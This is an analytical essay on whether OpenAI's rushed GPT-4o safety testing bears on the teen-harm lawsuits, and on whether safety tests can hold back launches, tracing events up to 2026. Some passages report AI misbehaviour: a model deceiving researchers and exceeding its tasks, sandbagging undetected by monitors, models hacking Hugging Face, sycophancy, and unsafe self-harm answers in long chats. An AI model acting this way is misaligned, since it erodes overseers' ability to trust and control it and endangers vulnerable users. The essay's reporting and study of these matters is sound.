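The launch date may have left less time for other tests too. Fortune's source spoke of nine days of "safety assessments" by several teams, and OpenAI's red teamers did look at self-harm. Evidence of how much time those testers had could help the plaintiffs, but the Post's story doesn't provide any, because its witnesses were talking about the framework.

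### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the Raines in court in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a post from the same time, expressed sympathy for the family but said that the original complaint had included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. The post did not describe the mental health tests or discuss the test week.

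If OpenAI did run thorough tests of this kind, that weakens the link between the Post's story and the lawsuits, because these tests were separate from the ones that ran short of time. However, the company didn't say in its statement how long the test conversations were. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in another post, which their amended complaint quotes, that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that after many messages "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A model with this fault could easily pass a thorough set of short tests.

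OpenAI replied more generally to the eight states in October 2026. It said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This reply describes ChatGPT in 2026 and has little bearing on what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o in May 2024.

### A perfect score that fell to 73.5%

The Raines' best evidence about testing comes from OpenAI's system card for its new model GPT-5. The card, published on 7 August 2025, included GPT-4o's scores for comparison. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but 73.5% when the test ran over several rounds of conversation.

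The lawyers describe these scores as success rates for "identifying" such requests. The scores presumably measure how often the model avoided an unsafe answer, as in a similar test in GPT-4o's system card. If so, GPT-4o answered unsafely in about one in four of the longer tests.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched in May 2024 could have scored higher or lower than 73.5%. The GPT-5 card came out almost 15 months after the launch, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in the meantime. The complaint does not identify the version behind the figure, but OpenAI presumably tested one that was current in 2025. The longer tests may also have used harder requests, in which case conversation length accounts for only part of the drop.

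The lawyers infer from the two scores that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". This may well be true of the automated tests, where a score of 100% should have made someone suspect that the questions were too easy. It is less likely to be true of the red teaming, since people trying to make a chatbot misbehave rarely stop after one message.

The figures show that a test with several rounds could reveal a weakness that single messages missed. But the Raines' explanation of the weakness is hard to reconcile with their complaint about the test week. If OpenAI was using the wrong kind of test, running it for longer would only have produced more perfect scores. A company with the right test could probably have run it within a week, since software can play the user and hold thousands of conversations at once.

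### Whether a longer test week would have prevented the harm

For the test week to explain a death, all of the following would have to be true:

1. OpenAI had too little time to test GPT-4o before the launch.
2. With more time, it would have tested how the model treats distressed people in long conversations.
3. Those tests would have revealed the problem.
4. OpenAI would then have fixed the model or held it back.
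5. The fix would still have been in place when the person used ChatGPT, and would have prevented the harm.

The shortage of time is the easiest part to prove, at least for the Preparedness tests. It is much harder to prove what OpenAI would have done with more time. The Preparedness team would presumably have spent another month on hacking, biology and persuasion, because those were its job. Some other team would have had to think of testing long conversations with vulnerable people. OpenAI's statement that it had "learned over time" about the weakness suggests that nobody there considered it urgent in May 2024. The plaintiffs could fairly reply that tired people with no spare time rarely think of new tests, but that would be difficult to prove.

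Suitable tests would probably have found some problems. The later score of 73.5% came from conversations of several rounds, far shorter than the months of daily use that the Raines describe. Emotional dependence would have been harder to find, because it develops in the person as well as in the model's answers. OpenAI would have had to follow real users for months to study it properly, longer than any plausible delay to the launch. Altman has defended learning about such problems after release. At the TED conference in April 2025, he said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by "deploying them to the world" and getting feedback while the stakes are fairly low.

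The evidence on how OpenAI responds to a bad result of this kind is mixed. It published the 73.5% score on the day it released GPT-5, withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT around the same time, and then restored it because paying users wanted it back. OpenAI may have relied on other safeguards by then, and withdrawing a model people are attached to is harder than delaying one they have never used. Still, it offered GPT-4o in 2025 despite the model's poor score on a relevant test. However, OpenAI delayed the voice mode in 2024, partly for safety, which suggests that it might also delay a model after a bad result.

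The final step is probably the weakest, because OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o and its instructions after the launch. The Raines themselves allege that on 12 February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". They say that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose sharply afterwards. If that change contributed to his death, no test in May 2024 could have caught its effects, because OpenAI made the change nine months after the test week.

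Both complaints quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but the admission concerns a version that Adam never used. OpenAI wrote it on 29 April 2025, about an update that it had released only days earlier and then withdrawn. Adam had died on 11 April, before that release. The admission is still good evidence that OpenAI could release a sycophantic model without noticing in time.

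Suppose a juror accepts that testing time was short and gives each of the other four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Plaintiffs in a civil case normally have to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so this explanation would fail even though each step seemed likely.

### A rush that affected more than the tests

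The Raines also link the launch date to the harm in another way. They allege that the hurry over GPT-4o forced OpenAI to cut short its work on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and that this produced contradictory instructions. For example, the model was supposed to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions".

This is a better argument than the one about the Preparedness tests because instructions about suicide affect how a chatbot treats a suicidal person. People in a hurry do write conflicting rules. The timing is also suggestive, since the Raines date the new instructions to 8 May 2024, five days before the launch.

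But elsewhere in the amended complaint, the family's lawyers explain the same instructions differently. They allege that OpenAI deliberately dropped an old rule of refusing to discuss self-harm because refusals made people use ChatGPT less. If so, the company got the behaviour it wanted, and more time would not have changed it. A jury could believe that OpenAI made some of these choices on purpose and others in haste, but the lawyers would have to say which were which. They would also have to explain why they say in one place that the new instructions replaced refusals and in another that the instructions required them.

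### How the test week could matter in court

The families can win without proving anything about the test week. The Raines' claims include strict liability for a defective design, which requires them to show that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. How carefully OpenAI tested the product does not determine whether it was defective. Another of their claims concerns OpenAI's conduct after the launch. They allege that its systems could recognise a user in crisis and end a conversation, but that the company chose not to use this ability for suicide and self-harm.

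The test week is more useful for the Raines' negligence claims, where jurors decide whether a company took reasonable care. Their lawyers could present it as a sign of how OpenAI generally treated safety work when a launch was near. OpenAI would probably reply that bioweapons tests are irrelevant to a case about suicide, and a judge might exclude some of the evidence for that reason.

Florida may have the most direct use for evidence about the test week. One of the state's claims is that OpenAI deceived consumers by falsely saying that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". To prove that, the Florida Attorney General would have to compare what the company told the public about its tests with what it actually did, but would not need to show that longer testing would have saved anyone. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and an order to stop the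 practices.

### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate 12 of the California suits and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By late July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

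OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause a related federal case over a man's delusions about conspiracies against him, because of a similar case in state court. Seeborg declined in April 2026 and accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", Courthouse News reported.

None of these rulings concerns how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. If the cases go ahead, the families' lawyers can demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath, including about who refused the testers more time.

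## Whether a safety step can hold back a launch date

A safety step is binding if the company would delay or change a launch when a model fails the step or the step isn't finished in time. A test can be binding even if every model passes it, because the definition depends on what the company would do if one failed. For example, a mechanic's inspection of a coach on the morning of a school trip is binding if the head teacher would cancel the trip or hire another coach on learning that the brakes are bad.

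Whoever decides on the launch needs the authority to delay it, and must be willing to do so even when people are eagerly waiting for the release. The testers need enough time to examine the model. If any of these conditions is missing, the company may release a dangerous model.

OpenAI's chief executive and its board each had the formal power to stop the GPT-4o launch. The employees who complained to the Post doubted that these leaders would have used it, and also doubted that the testers had enough time to find a reason for stopping the launch.

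OpenAI has since described the testing time generously. In a statement in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it wrote that outside red teamers had versions of GPT-4o "for several months before deployment". That fits the voice mode, but red teaming began only about ten weeks before the 13 May launch and mostly concerned everyday harms. Testers had only the test week to check the final model for catastrophic risks.

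### An alarming result on day five

If the test week began on Monday 6 May, day five was Friday 10 May, three days before the launch. If GPT-4o had unexpectedly solved a string of professional hacking tasks that Friday, and the testers had reproduced the result by evening, OpenAI would have launched the earlier version on Monday under the fallback plan. The test would have been binding because it changed which version launched, even though the date stayed the same.

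The leaders probably would have done this, because releasing a dangerous hacking tool would have hurt the company far more than releasing a slightly weaker chatbot.

An unclear result would have been a harder case. After the launch, an analysis put GPT-4o's persuasiveness above OpenAI's internal standard, and the company later blamed a flaw in the method. Suppose that result had arrived on the Friday before the launch, and someone suspected a flaw but couldn't prove it by Monday. The leaders had the final say on ratings, so they could have accepted the suspicion and kept the rating at medium. With a live event three days away, they would have wanted to believe it. The earlier version would probably have been about as persuasive, so the cautious choice would have been to delay the launch, which the fallback plan didn't include.

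### Unfinished tests on day seven

Suppose that on Sunday 12 May no test has gone badly, but experts have marked only half of the biology answers and nobody has read through the records of the autonomy trials. GPT-4o would then have no reliable rating in two of the four categories. OpenAI could wait another week, launch the earlier version or treat its first impressions as a rating.

Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o, since Fortune's sources described an unfinished assessment and a refusal to allow more time. If they were right, OpenAI launched the model on preliminary findings. But the Preparedness representative said his team completed its tests, and if that is correct, the problem did not arise, at least for those tests.

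The fallback plan covered only bad results, so the tests may have been binding if the model clearly failed, but not if the testers ran out of time. This is a serious gap because a rushed test is more likely to produce an unfinished or doubtful result than a clear failure.

### The argument from a fixed date

The complaint about the launch party suggests a stronger argument, that the tests could not have been binding at all:

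1. If the tests were binding, the launch depended on their results.
2. OpenAI's leaders chose 13 May, and invited staff to celebrate, before the final tests began.
3. So the launch did not depend on the results.
4. So the tests were not binding.

The third step of the argument doesn't follow from the second. Space agencies announce launch dates months ahead and still postpone when an engineer finds a leaking valve. Almost every product has a planned launch date, and the Preparedness team could not have booked its human evaluators without one.

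OpenAI also expected GPT-4o to pass, which is enough to explain why it planned the party before testing was finished. The early planning doesn't rule out that OpenAI would have delayed the launch if the model had failed.

OpenAI delayed the voice mode in the summer of 2024, so it can move a launch date. But it wasn't trying to beat a rival's conference then, so the delay doesn't show that it would have postponed the May launch.

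The argument is better if it starts from the leaders' refusal to give the testers more time, because that shows they were committed to the launch date and hadn't merely planned it. Even so, they refused only to wait for further tests, and they might still have acted on a bad result from the tests they had.

A single successful launch can't show whether a safety step can hold back a launch date. If one model in twenty fails its tests, a company that always acts on a failure and a company that never does will act the same way in the other nineteen launches. OpenAI's later launches are more informative because some of them involved bad results, unfinished tests or both.

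### From months to days

After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised more time for testing before major launches. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testing times had shrunk. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to test new models and that the testing was less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com.

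City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that testers had six months with GPT-4, but some now had less than a week. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

Someone who had tested GPT-4 said in the Financial Times report that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into their work. On a one-week schedule, the public would have had those abilities before the testers knew about them. A team that already has the methods should be faster than the GPT-4 testers, who were partly working out how to do the job, but their experience is direct evidence that a week can be too short.

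OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves a lot of time on tasks that a computer can score, such as hacking puzzles, but much less when a result is confusing and someone has to work out what happened.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 promise, because OpenAI was defending shorter tests after saying it would need longer ones.

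### The framework of April 2025

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Several of its changes affect whether a safety step can delay a launch.

| | Beta version, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | Medium risk or below after safeguards | A model with high capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
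| Review by the Safety Advisory Group | No clear duty to review every launch | The group reviews every launch the framework covers |
| Main tests | A mixture, including trials with people | Automated tests, with slower studies if the group wants them |
| Persuasion | One of four categories | Not in the framework |
| Safety drills | At least one a year | No longer a priority |
| Minimum time for testing | None | None |

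The clearest improvement is that OpenAI must run its automated tests before it deploys a covered model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which then recommends what to do. Employees can also ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, subject to some limits, so more people inside the company should be able to find out if a future test week goes wrong.

The chief executive, or someone they name, still makes the final decision. The new text explicitly allows this person to accept remaining risks and make the "go/no-go decisions". The leaders can still act without the advisory group.

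Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its old limit of medium risk. The practical change is smaller than it sounds, because the beta version of the framework also let OpenAI release a highly capable model once safeguards had reduced the risk to medium. But deciding whether safeguards are "sufficient" depends even more on judgement than a rating did, and OpenAI's leaders make that decision.

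OpenAI said it had dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved", presumably meaning that it handled low and medium models the same way. Still, medium had been the highest level allowed for release, and GPT-4o's persuasion score had been close enough to other levels to cause a dispute.

#### Faster tests

OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing had to keep up. For most models, this could solve the problem of reaching a launch date with testing unfinished, because tests that take only hours are more likely to be done in time.

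If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", OpenAI's term for slower studies that include laboratory work and red teaming by experts. This could delay a launch for weeks, so it is probably the most likely candidate for a binding step in the new framework. But the group does not have to ask for one when the automated results look fine, and OpenAI's leaders can remove its members at any time.

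OpenAI also narrowed its promise on elicitation. In the beta version, it promised to test models fine-tuned for misuse. In the 2025 version, it promises to test a variant that rarely refuses, using the best available tools, but mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if outsiders will get the model's weights. This change makes it easier to complete a test quickly, but it also makes a low score somewhat less reassuring.

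#### Persuasion and the rival clause

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its new framework because it did not think the risk met the framework's definition of severe harm, which required thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or enormous economic damage. As a result, a finding like the disputed one for GPT-4o could no longer block a release under the framework.

The new framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

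The argument for the 2025 clause is that withholding a model achieves little when an equally dangerous one is already available. However, the clause could allow a rival's release to lower OpenAI's safety standard, just as a rival's plans had reportedly determined the launch date in 2024. The conditions are strict enough to prevent the most careless uses, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

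OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the critical level. But in August 2026, when OpenAI already had a model that might have reached that level, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the rewrite as still to come.

### Launches that OpenAI slowed

OpenAI has also moved launch dates for safety reasons, and the delays became more serious over time.

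In the summer of 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open model, whose weights anyone would be able to download. OpenAI had already delayed the model once. He wrote that the company needed to run more safety tests and was "not yet sure how long it will take us", according to Samaa TV. This is the closest real case to the unfinished tests on day seven, because Altman gave up the date without setting another, even though he had not announced a bad result. He also wrote that weights can't be taken back after release, a reason that would not have applied to GPT-4o.

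#### GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

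OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary.

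In May 2024, a preliminary finding that GPT-4o was safe was reportedly enough for OpenAI to launch it, whereas in August 2026 a preliminary finding that a model might be dangerous was enough to slow its launch. If a company holds back whenever it can't rule out a danger, its testers can delay a launch simply because they haven't finished, but only after something has worried them.

After a short delay, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

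It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully followed its own rule. For a critical model, the 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI halted only some of its development, but it could argue that its new safeguards met the requirement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions and monitoring of everything the model does. Constantin reported that the new monitoring alone added about 20% to computing costs. But the people who decided that the safeguards were good enough also wanted to release the model.

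#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model had tried to deceive researchers during testing and gone beyond the tasks they gave it.

OpenAI delayed a later model over security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

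This is the best evidence that a safety test at OpenAI can be binding. The company gave up a planned launch of a commercially attractive model because of a test result, and it did not release a slightly older version that day instead. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision meant perhaps a month or so without a better model.

### Why 2026 was different

The simplest explanation for why OpenAI launched GPT-4o but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra is that the results were different. Nobody is known to have brought OpenAI's leaders a bad result for GPT-4o before it launched on 13 May 2024, so the same leaders might have made both decisions with the same attitude to safety.

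OpenAI's other launches that September support this explanation. It released GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, about a week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The rules and the public mood can hardly have changed much in a week. GPT-6.1 Astra differed from the others in how it behaved in testing, so the test results were probably the reason OpenAI cancelled it.

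But a company finds bad results only if it looks for them, and OpenAI was looking harder. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own internal use and counted how often the model misbehaved. GPT-4o's main autonomy test had 100 trials. Computers could do much of the later work, so the number of tests doesn't measure effort, but rare misbehaviour is far more likely to appear in 54,000 tasks than in 100.

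Testing has also become harder. OpenAI found that when GPT-6 Astra was instructed to underperform in tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. There is no suggestion that GPT-4o could do this. A clean result from a quick test therefore deserves less trust now than in 2024, and testers have a stronger case for more time.

#### The part played by the rules

The rules explain fairly well why OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the critical level, and OpenAI paused some development when a model came close to that level.

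They explain GPT-6.1 Astra less well. The 2025 framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It doesn't track lying to researchers or exceeding instructions, although it treats such behaviour as a research subject and as relevant to safeguards. OpenAI seems to have cancelled the launch mainly under a separate standard for alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people intend. If so, a safety step can hold back a launch without being in the framework's release rule, provided that the leaders are willing to act on it.

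By September 2026, OpenAI also had what it called a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". It was designed to stop a model that failed from reaching the company's own staff or customers. This step comes much earlier in the release process than the GPT-4o test week did.

A formal power can also go unused. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, state attorneys general secured commitments that left the nonprofit in control of safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) saw early signs that the nonprofit was exercising less oversight than the commitments intended. The group has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans, so it is not a neutral judge, but it is right that the existence of a power is little evidence that it is used.

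#### The part played by outside pressure

In May 2024, the main outside pressure was to launch before Google. By 2026, much of the pressure was to delay releases. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September former researchers issued widely shared warnings, employees resigned, and Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals. One day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

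A cynic could say that the company had found a good moment to look responsible. It was short of computing power and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, so it had less to gain from another popular model. It had also launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so customers already had something new.

These considerations made the delay easier, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose to delay that model. If it had only wanted to save computing power or impress the White House, it could have held back GPT-6 Sol or Luna the week before. Most likely, the bad result gave OpenAI a reason to stop, and the circumstances made it easier to act on. The 2026 cases don't reproduce the first thought experiment, in which a bad result comes three days before a live event designed to upstage a competitor, so nobody has yet seen what the company would do in that situation.

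### Outside assessors and automatic stops

In November 2026, OpenAI described two changes that rely less on its leaders' willingness to stop. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online. Staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

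An automatic stop is as binding as a safety step can be, because nobody has to make an unpopular decision under pressure. But it halts a training job, not a product launch, and a monitor can react only to dangers it was set up to detect. OpenAI also said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, as one would expect if the requirements were binding, though this is the company's account of its own conduct.

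The second change was to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Both assessments are far longer than a week of testing, and neither has to end just before a launch.

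Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some dangers. The Hugging Face incident, for example, arose much earlier in development. If Apollo is right, even a binding test in the last week before release would leave people exposed to whatever a model does before then. GPT-4o was too weak for this to matter much, but it matters for OpenAI's current models.

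Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and credited OpenAI with acting voluntarily, but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise.

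One term that bears closely on the GPT-4o dispute bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an OpenAI tester told an assessor that the safety team had begged for another week and a senior executive had refused, Apollo could not report this unless it met one of those conditions. But Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions, which would at least alert readers.

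None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a launch. Assessors can still make a bad decision more embarrassing by finding problems that OpenAI missed and telling the public about them. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### What California's law adds

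In 2024, OpenAI's framework was a voluntary promise. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

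The law sets no minimum time for testing, so it would not have forbidden a one-week test, but it would have made the episode easier to judge. If GPT-4o had used enough computing power for the law to cover it, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its results by 13 May 2024, not in August. Skipping a promised test could also have been an offence.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that must follow its own framework takes a legal risk with every precise commitment in it, and can avoid that risk by writing "where appropriate" instead. A promise to test for at least 20 days, for example, would be enforceable, so companies may be slow to make it.

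In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's main document on severe risks, but OpenAI notes that some of its practices go beyond what the law requires and that it may define catastrophic risk differently. If a court decides that only the Frontier Governance Framework counts as the framework the law obliges OpenAI to follow, a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be no more enforceable than it was in 2024.

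In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as highly capable in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before such models are used on a large scale inside the company, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

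The framework partly supports each side. Its list of safeguards does not make the requirement conditional on long-range autonomy, but the neighbouring description of the danger does mention it. Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the accusation had no legal force by itself. It did show how a dispute about the GPT-4o tests might have gone if the law had existed in 2024. The argument would have been about OpenAI's written promises, which did not cover how long the tests would last.
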